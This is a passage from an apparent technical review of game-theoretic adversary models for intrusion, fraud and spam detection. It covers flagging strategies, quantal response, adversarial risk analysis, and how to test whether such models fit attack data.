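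They illustrate the method with 284,807 European card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replace the recorded frauds with a modelled fraudster who gains the transaction amount if undetected and nothing otherwise. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of the payment's amount. When that fraction is 0.6%, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which limits the fraudster's expected gain to about €70. At 7.4%, the bank flags the same payment only about 10% of the time, and the expected gain rises to about €630. The example uses only one of the dataset's features and is meant to show the form of the solution.

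### Simultaneous play, commitment and the worst case

So far, neither player has seen the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the attacker learns the defender's flagging probabilities before acting, though not the outcome of each random draw. In a worst-case model, the defender assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. All three models lead to the same defence in the two-rate example, because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. A defender who flags 75% of high-rate traffic loses 0.64 under either attack.

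The models give different results when the damage to the defender differs from the reward to the attacker. Suppose a high-rate attack does 20 units of damage but still earns the attacker only 5. In simultaneous play, 40% of attackers still choose the high rate, because the damage occurs whether or not the defender flags the attack and so does not affect whether flagging is worthwhile. A defender who can commit publicly does much better by flagging 76% of high-rate traffic. The high-rate attack then earns the attacker 1.96, slightly less than the low-rate one, so every attacker moves to the low rate. A defender who assumes the worst case expects high-rate attacks regardless and always flags them.

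| Model | What it assumes about the attacker | Work needed to solve it | High-rate traffic flagged | Defender's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | Knows the payoffs but not the defender's choice | Hard in general; one linear program if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one | 75% | 1.84 |
| Commitment | Sees the flagging probabilities and responds to them | One linear program per possible attack, for a single type of attacker | 76% | 0.64 |
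| Worst case | Wants to do maximum damage | One linear program | 100% | 0.72 |

The worst-case defender fears a loss of 3.52 but loses only 0.72, because attackers care about their own payoff and choose the low rate. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise zero-sum models for this pessimism. Here it adds little to the defender's loss, and it protects against mistakes about the attacker's payoff. If the high-rate attack in fact earned 5.2, attackers would prefer it to the low-rate one at a flagging rate of 76%, and the committed defender's loss would rise to 3.64, while the worst-case defender's would stay at 0.72.

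Another reason to plan for the worst case is that it is simple. In *Game Theoretical Adaptation Model for Intrusion Detection System* (2011), Rehak, Pechoucek and colleagues used games to reconfigure a modified commercial intrusion detector while it ran. They found that choosing the configuration with the best worst-case result was computationally trivial, gave very consistent results and needed no model of the attacker's payoffs.

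### Separating prediction from decisions

In the equilibrium of the two-rate example, high-rate attacks make up 8% of all records (0.2 × 0.4), and high-rate records from ordinary users make up another 8% (0.8 × 0.1). A perfect learning algorithm trained on this traffic would give each high-rate record a 50% chance of being an attack. If a missed detection and a false alarm are equally bad, the defender does equally well by flagging such a record or letting it through, so they cannot work out from this probability how often to flag. The 75% flagging rate comes from the attacker's payoffs, which are not in the training labels.

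This is a reason to separate learning from operational decisions, as Li and Vorobeychik did in 2015. Learning then only infers what attackers prefer, and the optimisation that sets the flagging probabilities can account for operational limits. In the example, the equilibrium strategy flags 7.5% of normal records. If the organisation can tolerate only 5%, it can flag at most half of the high-rate traffic. All attackers then choose the high rate and get a payoff of 3, and the defender's loss rises from 0.64 to 0.76. When the limit changes, the defender can solve the optimisation again without retraining the detector.

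A defender can also choose an existing detector's threshold at random. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisy and colleagues used sample ROC curves from a network intrusion detector and found that randomising over several thresholds forces a rational attacker into less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the defender's expected cost.

An earlier paper by Vorobeychik and Li (2014) has a less encouraging result about switching at random between two whole classifiers. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. An attacker with a specific target finds an input that fools one of the classifiers. If the defender uses that classifier, the attack always succeeds, and otherwise it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The best defence is to use each classifier half the time, even if one is more accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability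 1 − Δ/2. But two accurate classifiers rarely disagree. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, Δ is at most 10%, and the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time.

Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender facing indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without careful selection, should usually use the better classifier alone. Their reverse-engineering experiments on spam data fit the theory. Switching randomly between two classifiers made the defender's rule harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more data and the classifiers became more alike. Randomness helps only when the options differ in ways that matter to the attacker, such as whether high-rate traffic is flagged or ignored.

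### Smuggling data out through DNS

*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) models data theft through the Domain Name System (DNS) as a game. DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An attacker can split stolen data into pieces and hide them in the names that a computer looks up. The defender sees these lookups mixed with the user's own, so even a defender who knows the attacker's aims cannot tell exactly what the attacker sent.

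The game is zero-sum and the defender commits first. The defender may flag at most 5% of normal activity. The attacker earns a reward R if undetected and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is R times the chance of escape. The defender sees the attacker's traffic only when it is mixed with other traffic, which rules out a simple solution. If the defender could see the attacker's part separately, the best rule would be to flag it with probability 1 − V/R, or zero if that is negative, where V is the payoff left to the attacker. A simple search could then find the lowest V that respects the 5% limit.

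Petrova and colleagues therefore trained a neural network in two alternating steps. The algorithm searched for the attack that did best against the current network, then adjusted the network to flag that attack more often, with a penalty for exceeding the false-alarm limit. The data came from 20,000 real DNS queries, grouped by domain in 20-second windows. The network used three features: the total length of the queries, their total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and the number of special symbols. The reward was length multiplied by entropy, as a stand-in for the amount of stolen data.

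| Detector | Attacker's best expected payoff | Reward of that attack if undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained through the game | 58.75 | 146.69 |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 |

The attacker could expect to gain 46% more against the best standard detector than against the one trained through the game. The isolation forest shows why the attacker's goal matters. Judging by the figures, the isolation forest and the game-trained network each seem to catch the attacker's best attack about 60% of the time, but the best attack against the isolation forest carries almost 50% more than the best attack against the network.

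The comparison favours the game-trained detector because only that detector learned from the attacker used in the test. The test used a feature-space attack, in which the attacker chose feature values directly and sent no stolen data. Petrova and colleagues estimated the best attack from 30,000 random samples and may have missed a better one, although 10,000 repetitions gave values only between 58.37 and 58.75. A 5% limit would also be generous on a busy network.

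Their timings on artificial data show that an exact approach quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Dividing each feature into steps and solving a linear program took 0.1 seconds with one feature and 248 seconds with three. With five features it took 31 minutes, even with only four steps per feature, and with ten it did not finish within 24 hours. Training the neural network took 54 minutes with one feature and about three and a half hours with ten, but did not guarantee an optimal answer.

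### Disguising records from a statistical test

A Neyman-Pearson test is a statistical rule that maximises the detection rate while keeping the false alarm rate below a set limit. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) studies what happens to this test when an attacker can alter records before they reach the detector. The attacker wants to lower the detection rate but incurs a penalty that grows with the difference between the altered distribution of records and the original one.

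Hu and colleagues compare a passive detector, which treats the altered records as genuine, with a proactive one, which accounts for the possibility that an attacker has altered them. The proactive detector uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to assess what each record implies given the attacker's likely strategy.

Against the passive detector, the attacker's best strategy has a simple form. Write k for the weight of the penalty and D for the detection rate without alteration. The attacker makes the records that would cause an alarm rarer by a factor of e^(−1/k) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The detection rate becomes

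D · e^(−1/k) / (D · e^(−1/k) + 1 − D).

When k is very large, the attacker changes almost nothing, and when k approaches zero, the detection rate does too.

The case study uses 25,193 connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, a simulation of a US Air Force network, of which 11,743 are attacks. The only feature is whether the record shows a successful log-in. About 96.5% of attack records and 29% of normal records lack one, so a passive detector that flags every such record would catch 96.5% of unaltered attacks. The formula gives a detection rate of 91% with k = 1, but only 16% with k = 0.2, which Hu and colleagues use in their comparison.

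In the reported curves, the proactive detector does better than the passive one and, over most of the range, better than a robust detector designed for worst-case distortion. It still does worse than a detector that faces no distortion, partly because the attacker also alters normal users' records to make the two groups look alike. In a separate calculation with up to 15 records from the same user, the passive and proactive detectors both approach perfect accuracy, though the passive one is slower to reach a high detection rate and the proactive one is slower to reduce its false alarms.

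One yes-or-no feature from a 1998 simulation is weak evidence about modern networks. Few intruders also have the access needed to rewrite every record between the user and the detector. The formula is more useful, because it shows how strongly the predicted detection rate depends on k, a penalty that nobody has measured.

### Are the payoffs invented?

The same complaint applies to every number in the two-rate example. Nobody knows that an attacker loses exactly 4 when detected. Researchers have responded by testing how much the answer changes when the payoffs change.

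Dritsoula and colleagues varied the payoffs in a game where an attacker can access a server up to 100 times. The attacker earns 1 per access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. When they raised the reward per access, attackers attacked more often and gained more, and the defender lost more. When they raised the false-alarm penalty, the defender flagged only the more rewarding attacks, and the attacker's payoff rose in steps. A rough estimate of the penalty was therefore often as good as an exact one.

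In the two-rate example, with everything else unchanged, the defender should flag 75% of high-rate traffic for any false-alarm cost between 2 and 10. The same is true for any share of attacks between about 9% and 33%. If the share is below that range, the defender should flag nothing. Attacks usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic. If one record in 10,000 were an attack, flagging high-rate traffic would make sense only if a detection were worth at least about 1,000 false alarms.

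Even a small change in one of the attacker's own payoffs, however, changes the flagging probability. That probability is (5 − 2)/C_det, so it falls from 75% to 50% if the attacker's loss from detection, C_det, is 6 instead of 4. The defender can estimate the cost of false alarms from analysts' time, but the answer is more sensitive to the attacker's loss from detection, which the defender has to guess.

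The attacker's knowledge of the detector can matter as much as the payoffs. In another calculation, Dritsoula and colleagues gave the defender a second feature, the ratio of failed to successful connections, which helps identify people scanning a network for weaknesses. The defender clearly benefited while attackers were unaware of the feature. Once both sides knew about it and adjusted, most of that benefit disappeared, though the defender was still better off than without the feature. A defender who judged a new feature by its performance on old attacks would therefore overestimate its value.

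Researchers can measure some of the game's inputs. Rehak and colleagues inserted simulated attacks into live traffic to estimate how often each configuration of their detector would catch each type of attack. System administrators they consulted thought an earlier model made too strong an assumption in treating the attacker's gain as equal to the defender's loss. However, researchers cannot infer what attackers want from detection rates, and the estimated rates are accurate only if the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

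Roussillon and Loiseau let the defender weight several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs, instead of guessing one set of payoffs, but someone still has to supply the types and weights. Dritsoula and colleagues' equilibrium strategy caps the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker does. In the two-rate example, even an automated script that ignores the payoffs cannot push the expected loss above 0.64. The cap still relies on the defender's estimates of the damage, the value of a detection and the amount of normal traffic that looks like an attack.

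## What if the attacker makes mistakes or the payoffs are wrong?

The equilibria of the two-rate game depend on the assumptions that attackers always choose the most profitable action, however small its advantage, and that the defender knows what each action is worth to them. But intruders misjudge the risk of detection, work in a hurry or reuse whatever tool they have, and a defender cannot look up how much they lose when detected. Researchers have replaced the first assumption with a rule that lets attackers sometimes choose less profitable actions, and relaxed the second by inferring payoffs from behaviour or assigning probabilities to possible payoffs.

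### A rule for imperfect choice

Quantal response is a rule under which better actions are more likely but not certain. In its most common form, the logit, an attacker chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(λ·U(a)) / Σ e^(λ·U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter λ sets how reliably the attacker picks the better action. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely, whatever it is worth. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best action approaches one, and the rule becomes a best response.

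The formula can be derived by assuming that the attacker adds a random error to each payoff and picks the action with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular distribution, the logit formula gives the probability of each action. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that the errors can stand for miscalculation or for motives that the modeller left out. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply the same rule to a defender who makes mistakes when dividing a budget between two sites.

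In the two-rate game, a low-rate attack earns 2, and a high-rate attack earns 5 minus a loss of 4 if detected. Suppose the defender flags high-rate traffic half the time and never flags low-rate traffic. The high-rate attack is then worth 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3, and perfectly rational attackers would all choose it. The logit rule gives

P(high) = e^(3λ) / (e^(3λ) + e^(2λ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ)).

If 73% of attacks are high-rate, λ = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With λ = 3, the share would be 95%.

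The value of λ depends on the payoff scale. Doubling every payoff leaves the game unchanged but halves the λ that fits the same 73%. A defender can therefore reuse a λ from one study in another only if both measure payoffs in the same way.

### When data can reveal λ

If the defender flags high-rate traffic 75% of the time, both attacks are worth 2 to the attacker. The logit rule then predicts a 50% share for each, whatever λ is, so no number of recorded attacks could identify λ. Because 75% is the equilibrium flagging rate, a defender who follows the equilibrium strategy collects data that contain no information about how carefully attackers choose.

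Close to that rate, the data contain a little information about λ. At a flagging rate of 70%, the high-rate attack's payoff is only 0.2 higher, and its predicted share is 55% for λ = 1 and 60% for λ = 2. If λ is really 1, a sample of 100 attacks at the 50% flagging rate gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.4. At 70%, the same number of attacks gives a margin of about 2, and the defender would need roughly 20 times as many to reach the same precision as at 50%.

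A wrong payoff can also be mistaken for a different λ. If the attacker loses 3 instead of 4 when detected, the high-rate attack leads by 1.5 in expected payoff at the 50% flagging rate, and λ = 2/3 fits the 73% share as well as λ = 1 did with a loss of 4.

### How mistakes undo a commitment

Mistakes matter most to a defender who relies on attackers noticing a small difference. For example, the earlier defender facing high-rate attacks that do 20 units of damage commits to flagging 76% of high-rate traffic and expects to lose 0.64 per record. Flagging at that level makes the high-rate attack worth only 0.04 less to the attacker than the low-rate one. With so small a gap, about 49% of attackers with λ = 1 still choose the high rate, and the defender loses 2.11 per record.

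The defender's best commitment against these quantal-response attackers, called a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, is to flag all high-rate traffic. The low-rate attack is then worth 1 more to the attacker than the high-rate one, the share of high-rate attacks falls to 27%, and the defender loses 1.47. If the attackers are in fact perfectly rational, the defender loses 0.72 instead of 0.64. This extra loss of 0.08 is small compared with the 0.64 by which the commitment reduces the loss when attackers make mistakes.

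### Quantal response as insurance

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study this kind of insurance in a game about decoys. Their networks have 8 or 16 machines with real, published vulnerabilities, and the payoffs come from two versions of a standard severity score. The defender places a decoy on one machine, chosen at random with probabilities the attacker knows. The attacker then picks one target without knowing where the decoy is. The defender gains if the attacker hits the decoy and loses more if the attacker hits any other machine.

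The rival strategy comes from the standard Stackelberg model, which assumes that the attacker finds the best target and, in a tie, picks the one the defender prefers. Rahman and colleagues show that this assumption about ties causes most of the harm, because the standard calculation tends to create ties. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, it makes five machines equally attractive. The defender expects to lose 76.92 points but loses about 77.4 against quantal attackers, who split their attacks evenly among the five. With the older scores, nine machines tie, some of them much worse for the defender to lose than others, and the defender loses about 80 points instead of the expected 63.

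A quantal attacker hardly reacts to a tiny change in the defender's policy, such as flagging 76% of traffic instead of 75%. This weakens the usual justification for the standard model, which is that the defender can break a tie with such a change. To shift the attacker's choice noticeably, the defender has to open a payoff gap of about 1/λ, which may greatly reduce the defender's own payoff.

The quantal strategy did better in all 144 comparisons (four games, each with 36 combinations of assumed and true λ), so a defender who guessed λ wrongly still benefited. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 points. Both strategies put decoys on almost the same machines and differed mainly in the probabilities. Computing the quantal strategy took under a second, though the method searches from 50 random starting points and cannot guarantee the best answer.

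Rahman and colleagues also fixed the defender's assumption at λ = 2 and tested the resulting strategy against 18 simulated attackers, many of whom did not follow the logit rule. It did better than the standard strategy against 12 of them, about the same against two and slightly worse against four. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who accepts any nearly optimal target and picks the one that hurts the defender most.

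When the attacker was close to rational, the insurance lost the defender 0.12 to 0.24 points in four cases, all against attackers who concentrate on a single best target. Rahman and colleagues also give a premium of 0.4 to 2.4 points, but that figure compares each strategy's result against the attacker it was designed for, so it doesn't measure what a defender would lose by using the insurance against a rational attacker.

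The paper's abstract reports much larger gains, of 46% to 175%, from a separate test with 25 sets of game parameters. These are hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where a gain of 0.49 on a loss of 77 is less than 1%, and even recovering the whole 17-point shortfall under the older scores would cut the loss by only about a fifth. The consistent direction of the results is better supported than their size.

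All the attackers were simulated, each game was played once, and both networks used the same eight vulnerabilities. Rahman and colleagues suggest a λ between 2 and 10 for defenders without data, but that range depends on their payoff scale. They also note that the logit rule treats near-copies as separate options, a known weakness. If a modeller of the two-rate game listed two almost identical high-rate attacks instead of one, the predicted high-rate share would rise from 73% to 84%, even though the attackers had not changed.

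### Learning payoffs from three defences

A defender who doubts the payoffs can try to infer them from what attackers do. In the two-rate game, with q as the flagging rate for high-rate traffic, the logit rule implies

ln(P(high)/P(low)) = λ · (3 − 4q).

The log-odds of the high-rate share are a straight line in q, so the shares at two flagging rates determine the line. If the share is 73% at q = 0.5 and 50% at q = 0.75, it should be 88% at q = 0.25. The data determine the products 3λ and 4λ but can't separate λ from the payoffs, because doubling the payoffs and halving λ leaves every prediction unchanged.

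In *Three Strategies to Success*, Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) prove a general version for a defender who protects n targets with varying probabilities. Their main application is wildlife protection, where rangers defend against poachers. The attacker's utility for target t is w·p + c, where p is the probability that the defender protects t, and w and c are unknown and differ between targets. The attacker follows the logit rule, with λ absorbed into the utilities.

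Counting unknowns shows why three strategies are enough. There are 2n coefficients, but adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the attackers' choices, so one coefficient can be set to zero, leaving 2n − 1 unknowns. Each defender strategy gives n − 1 equations, which compare how often attackers choose each of the other targets with how often they choose the last one. Two strategies therefore give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, and a third supplies the missing equation.

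The protection of every target must change from each of the three strategies to the next, and the changes must not be so close to proportional that the equations give nearly the same information. The strategies don't have to be good, so a defender can learn from past mistakes. If the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the estimated utilities are accurate to within a small error ε, the strategy that looks best is within 8ε of the true best.

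The theorem also requires a reasonable number of attacks on every target. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues needed about 2,000 attacks per strategy to predict each target's share to within two percentage points on average. They consider this realistic for wildlife protection, since rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. They also tested the idea on records of people playing security games, with only 30 to 50 choices per game. In 26 of 30 games, learning from the three most different strategies predicted choices better than learning from the three most similar ones, though they ran no significance tests on this limited data.

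The result depends on utilities being linear in the level of protection. For polynomial utilities of degree d, Haghtalab and colleagues use 2d + 1 strategies and need much tighter control over them. The attacker must also know the protection probabilities and respond to them the same way throughout, which excludes attackers who learn from earlier attempts or deliberately mislead the defender.

The method is also harder to apply to intrusion detection, because it needs a count of all attacks, including those the detector missed. In the two-rate game, the defender never flags low-rate traffic, so a log of correct alerts would contain only high-rate attacks. Their share would appear to be 100% instead of the true 73%, and the defender would conclude that attackers were perfectly rational.

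### Putting probabilities on the attacker's payoffs

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and others introduced in 2009, is for a defender who cannot learn the attacker's payoffs but has some idea of their range. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies it to detectors. The defender assigns a probability distribution to each unknown, such as the attacker's gain from success, the loss from detection and the attacker's own estimate of the risk. A computer draws one value for each unknown, finds the attacker's best attack for those values, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack is best is the defender's probability that the attacker will use it.

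For each record it receives, the detector then lists the original attacks that an attacker could have turned into that record. It weights each attack by how common it is and how likely the attacker is to make the change, and compares the total with the chance that an ordinary user produced the record.

In this model, each simulated attacker chooses perfectly, and the randomness comes from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the defender in the two-rate game thinks the attacker's penalty for being detected is between 3 and 7, with all values equally likely. At a 50% flagging rate, the high-rate attack is better if the penalty is below 6, which has a probability of 75%. Quantal response with λ = 1 gives almost the same prediction at this flagging rate, but the two models' predictions differ at other rates.

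| Model of the attacker | 25% flagged | 50% flagged | 75% flagged | 100% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 1, detection costs 4 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Quantal response, λ = 2/3, detection costs 3 | 82% | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| Best response, detection costs between 3 and 7 | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The table gives the predicted share of attackers who choose the high rate. If a defender had only ever flagged half of the high-rate traffic, no amount of data could distinguish the two quantal response models, because both predict the same share. Distinguishing either from the third model would require a very large sample. Flagging 75% would distinguish all three, even though that rate provides no information about λ when the payoffs are known.

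Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each message. Under attack, a standard filter was 76% accurate and let through half of the spam, while their filter was 92% accurate and let through 18%. The test favoured their filter because the simulated spammer's payoffs equalled the averages the defender had assumed.

They then changed the spammer's beliefs about the risk of detection and compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that assumed a single known value for those beliefs. When the beliefs stayed close to that value, the two filters did about equally well, though theirs did worse if it assumed too much uncertainty. When the beliefs moved further away, their filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout.

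The method drops the assumption that both sides' strategies follow from a shared set of payoffs. Someone has to choose the probability distributions, and estimating the attacker's beliefs leads to a regress, because what attackers expect the detector to do depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when no more information is available and using a vague distribution for the rest.

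The computation is also heavy, because n words allow 2ⁿ possible alterations and the detector needs a simulation for each original message it considers. Limiting the spammer to one or two added words makes this manageable. Sampling half of the possible originals typically halved the running time and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) applies the same approach to malware authors who disguise their programs.

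### A bound without attack data

Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa (2009), in *Statistical Decision Making for Authentication and Intrusion Detection*, assume even less about the attacker. Their defender has plenty of records from legitimate users and none from attackers, and must decide whether a new record x came from a particular user or from an intruder.

The defender starts with a set of models of intruder behaviour, weighted by a prior distribution estimated from other users' records. Averaging over them gives the probability ξ(x) that an intruder would produce x. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa then update the weights as if x had come from an intruder, which gives more weight to the models under which x is more probable. They prove that the new average, ξ′(x), is never smaller than ξ(x). Using ξ′(x) in Bayes' rule therefore gives an upper bound on the attack probability calculated with ξ(x).

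Suppose two intruder models are equally likely, and x has a probability of 10% under one and 30% under the other, for an average of 20%. The update changes the weights to 25% and 75%, which raises the average to 25%. If one record in five comes from an intruder and the legitimate user produces x 5% of the time, the attack probability rises from 50% to 56%.

The bound is subjective because it depends on the prior. An intruder who produced x 60% of the time would fit neither model, and the true attack probability would be 75%, well above the bound. The defender must also supply the overall share of attacks, which Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa set at one half in their experiments.

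They tested the method on three and a half months of door-access records for 882 people in two Dutch office buildings, using other employees' records in place of intruders'. In all ten runs, the pessimistic models made fewer errors than one that used the unadjusted average. The fully pessimistic model produced about 2.5 false alarms for every missed intruder. A version that gave the new record half weight produced about 0.9, with a similar overall error rate.

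The method does not model the attacker's choices, so it doesn't require guessing the attacker's payoffs, but it cannot predict how an intruder would respond to a new threshold. A colleague's behaviour on an ordinary day is also a poor substitute for the behaviour of an intruder imitating the badge's owner.

### Can an added parameter fit anything?

Quantal response may fit data well only because it has an extra parameter to adjust, and the general form of the theory is even more flexible. Haile and colleagues prove that if the modeller can freely choose the distribution of the errors, quantal response can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

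In the two-rate game, for example, the high-rate attack is worth 1 unit more to the attacker than the low-rate attack at the 50% flagging rate, but suppose only 10% of attackers choose it. A modeller can say that attackers undervalue the high-rate attack by 2 units nine times in ten and overvalue it by 18 units the rest of the time. These errors average zero and reproduce the 10% exactly, but they don't explain why attackers choose as they do.

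The logit form with one λ is only slightly more restrictive in this example. At the 50% flagging rate, it can match any high-rate share from 50% to just under 100%, but nothing lower. It is much easier to refute when attackers have more options. If staying away is a third option worth 0, then λ = 1 implies shares of about 71%, 26% and 4% for high-rate, low-rate and no attack. No value of λ could produce shares of 70%, 10% and 20%, because a less valuable option can never have a larger share than a more valuable one.

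Changing the flagging rate also makes the model easier to refute. Once the 73% share has fixed λ at 1, the model predicts 88%, 50% and 27% at the other rates in the table without further adjustment. At the 75% rate it predicts 50% for any λ, while the Nash equilibrium of the original game predicts 40%, so a large enough sample could reject either prediction.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) develops a test that does not assume the logit form. It assumes only that the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change. With two actions, this means the share choosing one action cannot fall as its payoff advantage over the other grows. If the share choosing the high rate fell from 73% to 60% when the defender flagged less high-rate traffic, no fixed distribution of errors could explain the drop.

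In a laboratory experiment with several versions of a simple two-player game, Melo and colleagues rejected quantal response for the subjects as a group, but could not reject it for more than half of them individually. They attribute the contrast to large differences between people, although a test on one person's choices also uses less data, so it is less likely to detect a failure. Quantal response can therefore fail a test, but a defender who has seen attackers respond to only one detector setting has hardly tested it.

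## What does it mean for an adversary model to be consistent with attack data?

In the Sandia project, Davis and colleagues planned to measure whether an adversary model was consistent with attack data, but their statement does not define "consistent". Researchers use the word in two senses, and a model can be consistent in one sense but not the other.

### Two senses of "consistent"

In the statistical sense, a model is consistent with the data if a stated test on a stated sample does not reject it. The test calculates how often the model would produce data at least as far from its prediction as the observed data. By convention, analysts reject the model when this frequency, called the p-value, is below 0.05.

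In the other sense, a model is consistent if it fits the data at least as well as any other model in a given set. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. Their attacker and defender each have a set of possible models of the game, and the consistent ones are those with the smallest discrepancy from what the player observes. The set may be misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true model. Hammar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their learning method settles on the best-fitting models in the set, but those models may still fit poorly.

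Their motivating example is NotPetya, malware that spread in 2017 and was built to destroy data, not to collect payments. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. An analyst comparing it only with known types of ransomware would have found a best match and still misunderstood the attackers' goal.

From here on, "consistent" has only the statistical sense, and the closest model in a set is the "best-fitting" one.

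### Measuring statistical fit

In the two-rate game, the defender flags 75% of high-rate traffic, and the Nash equilibrium predicts that 40% of attacks will be high-rate. Suppose investigators find 50 attacks, of which 30 are high-rate. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. If a model predicts a high-rate share m, its log-likelihood is

30 · ln m + 20 · ln(1 − m).

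The log-likelihood is −37.7 at the predicted share of 40% and reaches its maximum, −33.7, at the observed share of 60%. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 8.1. If the true share were 40% and the attacks were independent, a statistic at least this large would occur with probability of about 0.004 (the p-value), so the test rejects the model.

Dividing the difference in log-likelihood by the number of attacks gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the observed shares:

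0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2n times the divergence for n attacks. With 6 high-rate attacks out of 10, the divergence is still 0.081, but the statistic falls to 1.6 and p rises to about 0.2. The model fits just as badly, but there is too little data to reject it. If the true share is 60%, a sample of 10 attacks has only about a 17% chance of leading the test to reject the 40% prediction, compared with about 84% for a sample of 50.

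The table applies the test to the four models that made predictions for a 75% flagging rate.

| Model of the attacker | Predicted high-rate share | Divergence from 30 of 50 | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, detection costs between 3 and 7 | 25% | 0.274 | 27.4 | below 0.001 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40% | 0.081 | 8.1 | 0.004 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1, detection costs 4 | 50% | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
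| Quantal response, λ = 2/3, detection costs 3 | 62% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

A defender who compared only the first two models would find that the Nash equilibrium fits better, even though the test rejects it. Two of the four models are consistent with the data, but they differ in how much the attacker loses by being detected. A coin toss, which also gives 50%, is consistent with the data too.

These p-values assume that the analyst fixed each prediction before seeing the attacks. An analyst who adjusted one parameter until the model predicted the observed 60% would get a perfect fit but have no data left to test the model, because a single observed share can determine only one parameter.

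### Scores and held-out attacks

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) argues against scoring a model by how often it predicts the right action, because that score depends only on which action the model rates most likely and ignores the probabilities. For instance, a model that gives high-rate attacks a 51% chance and one that gives them a 99% chance would each predict 30 of the 50 attacks correctly. Their average log-likelihoods per attack are −0.69 and −1.85, so the first model is much better by likelihood.

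If a model gives an action zero probability and even one attacker takes it, the log-likelihood is minus infinity, however well the model predicts everything else. A strict best-response model can fail this way because of a single careless intruder. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) found little agreement among researchers about which score to use. It sets out axioms that a score should satisfy and recommends the squared error between the predicted and observed shares of each action, which is never more than 2 when there are two actions.

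Whichever score analysts use, they should calculate it on attacks that they did not use to fit the model, since a flexible model can match accidental features of its training data. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) compared two models. In the simpler one, a form of quantal response, attackers weigh features of each target, such as its reward and protection. The more flexible one assumes only that attackers' behaviour does not change abruptly when the defence changes slightly. The flexible model predicted held-out attacks better on records of 655 poaching attacks in a Ugandan national park, but the simpler model did better on a smaller and cleaner set of online experiments, with about 40 attacks for each defence.

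Even the flexible model, the better of the two for the park, may have fitted badly. Sinha and colleagues measured error as the average gap between the log-likelihoods under the actual and the predicted attack probabilities. In 99 of 100 random splits of the data, the flexible model's error was at most 2.15, compared with 2.9 for the simpler model. Because the error is on a log scale, 2.15 corresponds to a factor of almost nine between the actual and predicted probabilities. Comparing the errors shows which model to prefer, but does not test whether either is consistent with the data.

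A single overall score can also hide a pattern that the model doesn't reproduce. To look for one, an analyst can simulate many datasets from the model and compare another feature of them with the real data. Suppose a model gives each attack an independent 60% chance of being high-rate, which matches the 30 out of 50. In simulated sequences with 30 high-rate attacks, the rate changes between consecutive attacks about 24 times on average. If the real sequence contained only 11 changes, fewer than one in a thousand of these simulations would contain that few or fewer. The model would have the right share of high-rate attacks but would be wrong to treat them as independent, perhaps because the same intruder carried out several attacks in a row.

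### Testing rational choice without choosing payoffs

Every prediction so far depends on assumed payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of game models for intrusion detection, argues that the numbers in these models are arbitrary without real data, and that attackers' preferences would be much harder to measure than the defender's own costs. Economists faced a similar problem with shoppers' preferences. They developed revealed-preference tests, which check whether any reasonable set of preferences could explain a series of choices.

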